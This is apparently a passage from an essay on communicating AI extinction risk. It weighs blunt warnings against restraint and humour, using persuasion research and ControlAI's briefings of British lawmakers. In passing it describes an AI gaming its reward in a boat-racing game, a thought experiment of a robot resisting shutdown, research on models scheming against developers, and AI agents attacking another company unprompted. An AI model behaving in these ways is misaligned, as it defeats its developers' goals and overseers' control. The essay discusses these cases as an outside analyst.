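He and Yudkowsky chose those seven, however, and few people ask for an endorsement from someone they expect to attack the book. In his post for MIRI, Soares says that emails to famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Nearly all the people with a tangential connection to the authors, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, reacted well. Soares deserves credit for reporting all this, because a reader who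 sees only the endorsements sees the most favourable part of the response.

The sample is also very small. Even if Soares had drawn the seven names at random from everyone in the profession, five out of seven would be compatible with a true share of strong supporters from about 29% to 96%.

The wording of the endorsements matters too, because they differ in how much of the book's claim they accept. Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to the President on national security, accepts most of the claim in the title, calling the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, once an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, says only that the issue demands attention. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, is "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", but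 he thinks his doubt may be a failure of imagination and supports prudent steps against the worst case. A measured message might have won the same qualified statement from him.

The endorsements show that talk of extinction doesn't automatically drive serious people away, although many of the advocates Soares was writing for had assumed it would. They can't show that bluntness works better than restraint, because there was no comparison group of officials who received a gentler book.

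### The dispute over SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Some of his friends helped draft it, and he advised them to say explicitly that AI threatens extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent that. They did not go that far, the legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

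One of the drafters took this as proof that Soares's advice was completely wrong. The drafter reasoned that the bill had been slightly too controversial, so a weaker version might have become law and a more frightening one would have done worse. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the existing companies. He thought both men saw AI as an ordinary young industry that some people wanted to overregulate, because the bill gave them no reason to see it differently.

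Soares admits that the veto can't decide between these readings. If such a bill had a 60% chance of failing under both the drafter's theory and Soares's, then its failure doesn't favor either theory, even if both sides feel vindicated. Newsom's explanation doesn't help much either. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security.

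In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It mainly requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This slightly favours the drafter, but it isn't a clean test, because a year had passed and AI had become a more familiar worry.

When a critic asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it because it was stronger, Soares said he had wanted a differently designed bill, not the same one with harsher penalties. He also recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that hindsight might be distorting his memory. If he remembers correctly, he and the drafters hardly disagreed about what would happen, but they wanted a law while he wanted a debate about extinction.

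The same critic thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that his own meetings had gone well since the summer of 2023, and that blunt speakers deserved part of the credit. Events since then fit the critic's explanation at least as well as Soares's. Public interest in AI catastrophe faded within months of the book's publication and came back when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

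Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten that MIRI and the people who favour small steps each believe their own message is the better publicity, though both say they would not adjust it for the sake of publicity. Those who favour small steps think a moderate message keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious talk and might rise up against AI if someone put the case without ambivalence. Each belief is convenient for the side that holds it, and needs more evidence than either side has offered.

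People with different risk estimates will also give different messages if they are honest. One participant in the discussion, reasoning from a 25% risk, could not sincerely say that AI development should simply stop, because some ways of stopping it might leave the world worse off. The participant compared such a call to that of Iranian leftists who confidently said the Shah's regime must end, and who were right about the regime but had not thought enough about what would follow it.

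### The case for restraint

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosopher's reply, objects that the editorial dismisses the danger without thinking through how people should manage risks in general. Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about extinction did not reduce people's concern about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). This is some evidence against the worry that such stories push present harms aside, but there are better arguments for restraint than the editorial's.

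A frightening message can backfire when its forecast fails, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The campaigner who made the forecast may lose credibility, and so may other campaigners. Weather forecasting provides evidence that false alarms do damage. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

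Careful people can also lose credibility when the dangers they warn about don't happen. Suppose a group issues ten warnings, each about a different danger that has a 10% chance of happening and is well worth acting on. If the dangers are independent, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of them happens. The public may then stop listening, even though the group made no mistake. The group's best protection is to state the 10% in each warning, because listeners who heard only "disaster is coming" will remember a failed prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone dies if somebody builds a superintelligence, but a listener may remember "everyone dies" and forget the condition.

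Restraint may also prevent despair. A recent graduate who had followed the subject since the 2023 statement commented on Soares's post that ordinary people become interested in AI risk, then lose heart because they see no way to influence it. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that people turn away from talk of extinction because they avoid reminders of their own death. That claim is uncertain, because some well-known experiments on reminders of death gave different results when other researchers repeated them.

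Ridicule is a danger mainly because it gives a politician an easy way out. In January 2025 Senator Cruz asked Elon Musk on his podcast, "How real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity?" Some of Soares's friends heard mockery and took it as a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that the senator was at least starting to think about the key danger. His reading is hard to refute, because if mockery counts as progress, it is hard to say what a politician could do that would count as a setback.

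Alarm can also divide people into camps. Under Soares's post, one commenter argued that campaigners should call the people who build advanced AI evil and shun them, since nobody will believe a threat is deadly if its makers are treated politely. After commenters made comparisons with Nazis, an alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that the comparisons did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Campaigners need him because he works on the problem they want solved. Another participant had warned that calling people evil makes it harder for them to change sides gradually.

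Some evidence suggests that a frightening subject needn't split audiences by party. For Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. A case for safety guardrails worked with all four groups when it began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with catastrophe. These were focus groups, not a random sample, and the consultancy's summary doesn't separate the effect of the message's order from that of its tone.

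Perhaps the most serious argument for restraint is that fear can be used to justify cruelty, as fear of overpopulation was used to justify forced sterilisations. Frightened people also think less about how likely a danger is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. In one experiment, people would pay only slightly more to avoid a 99% chance of a painful electric shock than to avoid a 1% chance. When the threat was a cash penalty, the amount they would pay depended much more on the probability. A frightened voter might support the same drastic law whether the risk from AI was 1% or 90%.

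Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the overpopulation campaign was wrong because of its violence and contempt for liberty, and that preparing for an apparent danger was reasonable. He is right that the lesson isn't to ignore danger, but the people who ordered the sterilisations also thought they were preparing for one. A communicator who frightens an audience, even about a real danger, therefore has some duty to say which measures she would oppose.

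### Threat and efficacy

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain how the same frightening message can move one person to act and another to stop listening. In the model, a listener first judges the threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If either seems low, the listener loses interest and the message has no effect.

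If the threat seems both serious and likely, the listener becomes afraid. She then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out. A smoker, for example, may believe that quitting would save her life but not that she can do it.

Listeners who believe they can act effectively against a danger try to control it by doing what the message recommends. Those who don't believe this try to reduce their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, decide that the threat is exaggerated, or get angry with whoever raised it. Frightening them further makes this response worse, because they have more fear to get rid of and still see nothing useful to do.

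Campaigners warning about AI don't always act on what the model implies. Extinction is already as severe as a threat can be, so describing boiling oceans at greater length doesn't make it more severe. Many listeners doubt that it will happen, at least in their lifetimes, and a communicator would do better to address that doubt, for example with a real incident. She also has to offer listeners something they can do. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, was already afraid of AI but felt that he couldn't do anything about it.

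According to the model, a blunt message suits some listeners better than others. A frightened lawmaker can act by introducing a bill, though she may doubt that it would work if China kept developing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty, which they say would work, but no ordinary reader can bring one about alone. They also recommend talking to friends, protesting and voting, which anyone can do but which seem small beside the threat.

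### What fear appeals achieve

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Most of the studies dealt with health and personal safety. Fear appeals changed people in the intended direction, with an effect size of 0.29 compared with less frightening messages or no message. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the fear group would outscore about 61% of the comparison group. Attitudes, intentions and behaviour all moved in the intended direction, with effect sizes between roughly 0.2 and 0.3.

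Frightening messages had about twice as large an effect when they told people that they could do something effective. The effect was also larger for a single act, such as getting a vaccination, than for something people had to keep doing. A frightening message may therefore do more to prompt a call to a lawmaker's office than to sustain years of campaigning. Depicting a great deal of fear worked about as well as depicting a moderate amount, so communicators seem to gain little by making a frightening message even more frightening.

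Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Even messages with no statement about efficacy helped, though less, although Witte's model predicts that fear without efficacy can backfire. This considerably weakens the argument from despair, but it hardly affects the arguments from false alarms or polarisation, because an hour-long experiment can't show what happens to a movement's reputation over ten years. People can also check that smoking kills, whereas campaigners against AI risk must first persuade listeners that the threat exists. And the studies made messages more frightening largely by changing how they described the harm, so the result is better evidence about alarming content than about an alarmed tone.

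Climate change is a closer comparison because individuals can't solve it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented climate facts in a gloomy style meant to arouse negative emotions. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious number-checking task in which each completed page paid for a real tree.

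Of the 11 climate change interventions, the gloomy message increased information sharing the most, by 12.1%. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3%, and having people write a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. No intervention increased tree planting. Several reduced it, including the gloomy message, though this may be because the longer survey had tired people. The benefits were largely limited to people who already accepted climate change.

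A campaigner who judges a gloomy message by clicks and shares is likely to overestimate how well it works, because sharing is the outcome that fear improves most.

Emotion also failed to produce action in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment with American parents. They read AI-written letters that claimed to come from a person living in 2050 or from their own future child. The letters increased empathy with people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to charity. Letters from the reader's own child did not have a meaningfully greater effect than the others. The results may differ from those of the 63-country study because participants in that study wrote the letter themselves, and so had to work out what they would say to the people affected.

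### Experiments on warnings about AI

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the tone of an AI warning while keeping its content the same. The closest studies changed the content people read, changed the style of texts that weren't warnings, or had no comparison group.

In one part of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 97 Americans before and after they read a "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risk and other large harms. Readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not, a ratio called a Bayes factor. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing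 control of AI.

The loss of confidence in testing should trouble campaigners, because independent safety tests are one of the most popular measures against AI risk. A warning that makes people doubt these tests raises fear while weakening the belief that something can be done. But the questions about testing differed before and after, which may explain part of the change.

The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions used human terms, such as saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while others described the models' mechanisms. The choice of terms made almost no difference to people's views. Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style. This remains a guess for warnings, because none of these versions was meant to alarm anyone.

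Specialists seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned on average after reading one of several texts on safety, at least one of which was vivid and emotional, but the data were too weak to establish an effect. The experts responded most favourably to an excerpt from Stuart Russell about alignment.

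In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard that March. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their estimate, 29 raised it. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

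The blunt message didn't drive this audience away, but the audience was unusual. Its median estimate was about 50% before Soares spoke, while AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. About half of those present are missing from the before-and-after comparison, and some of the rest may have felt they ought to report more worry after hearing him. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. They had no second audience that heard the same argument with a softer conclusion, so they can't say whether the response was due to bluntness or whether any competent explanation would have produced it.

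An older study, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, came close to the missing experiment but varied vividness instead of tone. Researchers had a June 2023 version of ChatGPT draft stories about AI risk that differed in vividness, then edited them to match in length and tone. They concluded that vivid stories raise concern. Because they deliberately kept tone constant, the study doesn't show the effect of tone, which is what advocates argue about.

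Another survey experiment, with 1,200 Americans, compared fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about extinction with a control message. The fearful appeal raised people's sense of the risk the most, and it had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. All the emotional appeals increased support for regulation, but the hopeful one increased it most, partly because it persuaded people that regulation would work. This result is what Witte's model predicts, but it doesn't settle the argument about tone, because hopeful and fearful messages contain different claims.

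A proper test of tone would give every group the same account of the Hugging Face attack, the same estimate of the risk and the same bill to support, and change only the adjectives and the delivery. If tone shifted support for the bill by an effect size of 0.1, researchers would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also have to check a month later who had called a lawmaker.

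## What humour adds and what it costs

A speaker who doesn't want to frighten an audience can use humour. Advice about humour is often too general to help her, because jokes about AI affect an argument in very different ways, and some are about speakers like her.

### Four kinds of joke

The most useful jokes about AI explain something. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had rewarded the program for points, expecting it to race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored about 20% more than human players on average. To get the joke, a listener has to notice that scoring points is different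 from winning the race, which is the idea behind reward hacking. But the joke also makes the fault look harmless, because the burning boat is only in a video game.

Other jokes only relieve tension. In *The AI Doc*, a documentary that reached American cinemas in March 2026, Sam Altman says calmly of becoming a father, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." Silverstein's *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* describes the response at the premiere as "half-laugh, half-gasp". A moment like that may help people sit through the next unpleasant fact, but it adds nothing to the argument, because Altman could be relaxed about having a child and still be wrong about AI.

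Satire attacks somebody. In 2021 the comedy writer Alex Blechman posted a joke about a technology company proudly announcing that it has built the Torment Nexus from the novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. People now use the phrase when a company seems to have mistaken a warning for a product idea. The accusation has some basis, since Greg Brockman read Eliezer Yudkowsky avidly before co-founding OpenAI. But sceptics dispute that advanced AI is a torment, and the joke gives them no reason to think it is.

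Sceptics have good jokes too. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The joke contains a real argument, that the danger is too remote to do useful work on yet. A campaigner who complains about mockery leaves that argument unanswered, so she would do better to laugh and then explain what has changed since 2015.

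### The "just a joke" discount

Humour could persuade people in several ways. They may pay closer attention because they want to get the joke, and they may like the person who amused them. They may think up fewer objections while they are enjoying themselves. Darren McKee probably had the listeners' goodwill when he discussed *Uncontrollable* on The Reality Check, since he is part of the podcast's team. *A Chat With Author Darren McKee* promises "a few laughs along the way".

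The drawback of humour is what researchers call message discounting. Listeners who decide that the speaker was only joking dismiss the message, even if they followed it closely. This danger is greater for warnings about AI, because many listeners already find it hard to believe that anyone means them seriously.

Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne measured these effects in 2007 by having 212 undergraduates each read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. In general, students who found the monologue funnier liked Maher more, read more closely and argued back less, but they also discounted the message more. These are correlations, so perhaps students who already liked Maher found him funnier.

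For their second study, the researchers adapted material by the comedian Chris Rock. They made some versions funnier than others, put his name on only some of them, and gave them to 204 students. Students read the funny versions about as carefully as the others but discounted them more, and the funny versions were no more persuasive at first. A week later, the comic material had gained influence. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect and usually explain it by saying that people remember a message longer than they remember their reason for dismissing it.

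Campaigners shouldn't count on a joke becoming more persuasive with time. *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies of humour and persuasion and found no support for this delayed gain, known as a sleeper effect. This meta-analysis deserves more weight than one experiment with 204 students.

Overall, they found a weak correlation of 0.13 between humour and persuasion. If the groups are equal in size, this corresponds to an effect size of about 0.26, close to the 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. Humour had its largest effect on knowledge, with a correlation of 0.23, or an effect size of about 0.47, compared with correlations of 0.12 for attitudes and only 0.09 for intentions. Humour should therefore help a speaker more in explaining reward hacking than in getting listeners to call a lawmaker.

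Walter and colleagues also found that persuasion rose with the intensity of the humour up to a point and then fell. Jokes related to the subject worked better on people who were highly involved in it, which favours the racing boat over a funny story about the journey to the meeting. *On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals* (Skurka, Eng and Oliver, 2022) reports that the same meta-analysis found no effect of humour on behaviour, and that parody was the only style that changed attitudes and intentions.

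### Funny messages about climate change

No experiment appears to have tested funny warnings about AI. The closest research again concerns climate change. In *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals*, Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned young adults to watch a frightening, funny or informative climate video, or a control video. The frightening and funny videos both made viewers more willing to engage in activism than the control video, but only the frightening one directly raised their sense of the risk.

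This result did not hold up, so campaigners can't rely on it as evidence that humour produces action without dread. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, repeated the experiment with the same videos and a similar sample, and neither video had its earlier effect. The funny video again raised perceived risk only among people aged 18 to 21, an age group that includes hardly any lawmakers.

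Skurka, Eng and Oliver tested parody on 1,507 American adults of all ages. In one video, an improviser narrated footage of mountains and waterfalls as the host of a fictional series called *Isn't Earth Wild*. In the other, the scenery boasted about itself. Both ended with the words "Earth is hilarious. Let's keep it that way" and a request to take action. People who watched either parody were slightly more certain that climate change is happening, and slightly more inclined to see it as a risk, than people who watched travel tips or factory footage. They were not measurably more supportive of climate policy or more willing to act. The same footage with uplifting music, meant to inspire awe, improved all five of the study's measures.

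The parody may not have been funny enough for a fair test. On a seven-point scale of amusement, it averaged 4.10, while the travel tips and factory footage averaged 3.69. The jokes also had little to do with climate change, and the researchers suspect their study underestimated the effect of humour.

Satire doesn't always stop people from arguing back. *Using humor to engage the public on climate change* (2019) describes an experiment with 141 people. Some saw a piece by the satirical newspaper The Onion that ironically called global warming a hoax, which made them think harder about the message and raise more objections. Others saw a Weather Channel piece that mocked both people who accept and people who reject human involvement in climate change, and they quickly discounted it. The experiment used only one piece of each kind, so the difference might come from the particular jokes, but it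 suggests that mocking both sides makes a message easier to dismiss.

Satire also usually mixes humour with anger, so it is hard to tell which affects the audience. Researchers tried to separate the two by editing a climate segment from Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show into versions with and without humour and with and without indignation. They claim only that a late-night host can affect young adults' sense of the risk and their intentions "under certain conditions", according to the abstract reproduced in thinc.blog's *Climate is No Joke, but Humor Might Help* (2019).

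### Comic introductions to AI safety

In a 2017 video for the YouTube channel Computerphile, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains why nobody could just switch a dangerous system off. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to make a cup of tea. A baby is in its way. The owner reaches for the stop button, but the robot fights her off because it can't make tea while it is off. So she makes being stopped worth as much to the robot as making tea, and the robot immediately presses the button itself because that is quicker. If she then moves the button out of its reach, the robot has a reason to frighten her into pressing it.

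In each punchline, a remedy that the viewer might have suggested fails, so anyone who follows the jokes also follows the reasoning. Because the story is a thought experiment, it can show why a system with a badly chosen goal might resist being stopped, but not how often real systems would.

Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, an illustrated online series, opens by calling the AI debate "100 debates in a trenchcoat", after the cartoon gag in which children stand on each other's shoulders to pass as one adult. The image can help newcomers see that two people arguing about AI may be arguing about different questions. Case also offers flashcards so that readers can test what they remember, which makes sense if humour mainly helps people learn. But one recurring character is a robot catboy maid, which readers who spend a lot of time online may love but which might make a legislative aide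 hesitate to forward the series to her boss.

McKee's examples are only mildly funny, but his example of a host who hides the mess in a cupboard won't make anyone feel left out. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he complained that characters in the parables spoke in an odd, forced way, but he didn't discuss whether the parables were funny. Reviewers who enjoyed the book, such as Johnson and Ian Leslie, still weren't convinced.

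### *The AI Doc* and its audience

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* has to hold its audience for 104 minutes. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, appears as an anxious father-to-be who asks more than 40 people what is going on. They include Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis; Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg declined. Roher's confusion is funny, and it lets him ask questions a viewer might be embarrassed to ask. Silverstein also mentions playful animations that explain complex ideas, and an interviewee who deadpans that AI workers need no sleep or breaks and "won't join a union", a joke at least as much about employers as about machines.

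The film switches between dread and utopian hope, and Silverstein says that the directors don't judge between them. This may be fair to the interviewees, but it could have the same effect as The Weather Channel's jokes about both sides. Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* gives the film four stars out of five and calls it "delightful, if cloying". Its reviewer sums up the debate as one in which nobody knows what will happen but everyone is convinced they are right. A viewer who leaves with that impression has an excuse to ignore everyone in the debate.

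In reviews titled after the film, Murray (2026) calls it timely, urgent and funny, while Shave calls it "a highly animated, anxious shrug". Shave expects it to feel like a panic attack to people who follow AI casually, and expects those who know the subject well to mostly nod along. The National Interest's policy article *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026) takes the film seriously despite its humour, using it to argue that Congress must not stay passive.

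The film ends with the question of what we are going to do. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group whose co-founders appear in the film, has a web page called *The AI Doc* that gives viewers a report on the laws and product standards the group wants and invites them to join. A frightened viewer can find something to do there, but only if she looks for the page after leaving the cinema.

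Nobody appears to have published a survey of the film's viewers. When Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at their Harvard talk, the median estimate of the risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of respondents afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Those results don't show what a funny film would achieve, but researchers could fairly easily ask cinema audiences the same questions.

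### A joke about extinction in a lawmaker's office

Humour may be most valuable for attracting a larger audience. A doctoral researcher who studied funny advertisements for social causes concluded that they may be worthwhile because they can reach more people, not because they are more persuasive. Suppose 10,000 people watch a serious video about AI risk and it persuades 4% of them, while 30,000 watch a funny one and it persuades 2%. The funny video persuades 600 people and the serious one 400.

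Humour can attract an audience, but this advantage disappears in a lawmaker's office, where the lawmaker and perhaps an aide have already agreed to listen. A joke about everyone dying can also make it easier for them to discount the claim the visitor came to make.

A joke may also be remembered after the meeting as a serious statement, because an aide's notes are unlikely to mention that the visitor was joking. In 2015 Altman told an audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be great companies. Critics still quote the line, usually without mentioning that he was being flippant.

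A visitor can still use some humour. Researchers who studied email negotiations found that opening with a bit of humour led to more trust and a more equitable deal. The visitor could joke about her own slides and describe the boat that caught fire, then state the risk of extinction plainly.

Sometimes the lawmaker makes the first joke, as Senator Ted Cruz did when he asked Elon Musk about killer robots. If the person briefing them looks offended, it would reinforce the impression that people who worry about AI have no sense of humour, but joking back would suggest that the subject isn't serious. They can laugh and then say, "No robots yet, but in July one company's AI agents attacked another company, and nobody had told them to."

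### Jokes for people who already agree

A drawing popular with people who follow AI shows a shoggoth, a many-eyed monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiley-face mask. The monster stands for a language model after its first stage of training, and the mask for the polite behaviour that developers add later. People who know this find the drawing a witty summary of the worry that a model's polite behaviour doesn't prove its aims are good. Anyone else sees a monster with a smiley face, and may conclude that the worry comes from horror fiction.

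An in-joke can keep up the spirits of people who work on extinction risk, but nobody can keep it inside the group once it is online. The Torment Nexus joke is easier to understand than the shoggoth meme, yet it amuses mainly people who already distrust technology companies. Skurka, Eng and Oliver cite a theory that people don't appreciate jokes about someone they like. If that is right, many engineers wouldn't appreciate jokes about their colleagues.

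*The Surprising Power of Satire* describes research in which satire led people to see its targets as lacking human qualities such as intelligence and emotional complexity. Presenting engineers as idiots is no more likely to win them over than calling them evil.

The parodies of nature documentaries didn't make fun of any political group, and they made Republicans, who are less likely than Democrats to believe that climate change is happening, surer that it is. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, so somebody should repeat it before campaigners rely on it. Miles's robot could reach people who doubt the danger from AI in a similar way, because viewers can laugh at it without having any opinion of OpenAI.

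## What lawmakers and their staff respond to

A lawmaker who agrees to hear about AI risk may give it 45 minutes between other appointments, and her visitor will probably end by asking her to take a position in public. Someone reading an introductory book can spend ten hours on it without ever telling anyone what she thought.

Some of the most detailed accounts of such meetings come from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British politicians, estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks such as drafting a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

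Few British parliamentary offices have anyone with time to research AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

Politicians also speak on the record. Anyone can search Hansard, the official report of Parliament's debates, for what a member has said about AI. A member who signs a statement about extinction may have to defend it to a journalist or a constituent, and García Martínez points out that the member can't justify signing just by saying it was "a compelling pitch from nice people". A good briefing therefore gives her a few points she can repeat in her own words.

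Lawmakers also need something to do. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says she has since raised possible next steps earlier in the conversation. This is the problem of efficacy again, but it is easier to solve for a lawmaker than for a truck driver, because a lawmaker can question a minister, speak in a debate or put her name to an amendment.

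### A briefing from opening to request

García Martínez prepares by reading what the member has said about AI. She opens by quoting the 2023 statement on extinction and handing over the list of signatories. If she began with "AI poses an extinction risk", the member would ask how, and an adviser from a campaign group lacks the standing to answer convincingly. Members read down the list, sometimes remarking, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She tells them that she was also surprised to see the people building the technology on it, and that she wondered what was worrying them.

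The statement gives no reasons, but this matters less in a briefing, where the briefer gives them next. García Martínez explains that engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI system learns from large amounts of data, and its makers can't tell how it works by inspecting it. She adds that companies are now building agents as well as tools. Then she gives an example, such as an experiment by the research group Apollo Research on whether leading models can scheme against their developers. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when a system deceives people or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. Since July 2026, briefers have also been able to cite the Hugging Face attack, which happened outside a laboratory.

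The case for regulation follows:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk industries, such as aviation and medicine.
2. Companies in those industries must show that a product is safe before the public uses it.
3. So AI companies should have to do the same.

Members usually understand this comparison at once, but it is weakest on what counts as showing that a system is safe. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will bear the load it must carry, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for an advanced AI system. A law that demanded the same standard of proof might therefore effectively ban such systems. ControlAI would welcome that, but a member who thinks she is supporting something like a drug trial should know that the law could have this effect.

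García Martínez also brings opinion polls and press cuttings. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run, 87% of people in the UK wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. When she takes out the cuttings, members often ask, "Can I keep them?" The cuttings may help her get members' attention. In an experiment by Sevenans, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, 410 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel paid more attention to information when it came through the media than when it came in a personal email.

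Some members suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One member was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, because "that is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly. This is a polite way to expose the assumption, though it only shows that a board might fail. Defeatist members ask how Parliament could manage AI when it can't even get videos of suicides removed from the internet. She replies that this is why Parliament should act before the technology is released. This is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't show that Parliament would do any better this time.

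García Martínez ends the meeting by asking for a signature on ControlAI's statement and, if she remembers, for the name of a colleague who might be interested. She pays more attention to the answers than to compliments, because politicians are polite and won't tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time.

### Over 100 signatures

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the total and members of the Lords 35%, and most of the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. Some MPs and staff who were first shown its statement predicted that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had added their names.

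The public support ControlAI won from politicians is stronger evidence for Nate Soares's view of officials than the endorsements he collected for his book. ControlAI approached politicians far more widely, and those who agreed did so publicly, while the members of Congress who praised the book to Soares would not praise it in public.

However, the statement is easier to sign than the staff's prediction suggests. It accurately reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also praises specialised AI for boosting growth and public services. Signers themselves say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. A member can sign all this while thinking extinction unlikely, and without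 supporting a ban. The statement is well drafted, but its 100 supporters don't necessarily expect AI to cause human extinction.

The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because each was taking a risk alone. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. In her first account, García Martínez says a third of the lawmakers she met had signed. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, later put the figure at about half. If a third of the first 70 briefings gained a supporter, and half of all 140 did, then about two-thirds of the later 70 did. Part of that rise may come from lawmakers who were briefed early and took months to decide.

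One lesson García Martínez draws from these meetings is to say how certain you are. Everyone who lobbies Parliament sounds confident, so she thinks visitors earn more trust by knowing their subject well and admitting when a question falls outside it. The experiments on uncertainty give this some support, since stating a range did little harm to trust. She doesn't always follow her own advice. In the same account she writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", although most people in the field think catastrophe is far from certain.

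Another lesson is to give every party the same message. A member's background in computer science, or a child who works in technology, affected her meetings more than party did, although she had expected Conservative and Labour members to need different approaches. Members also compare notes, so a campaigner who tells the two parties different things will lose the trust of both. She does tailor her examples to the person.

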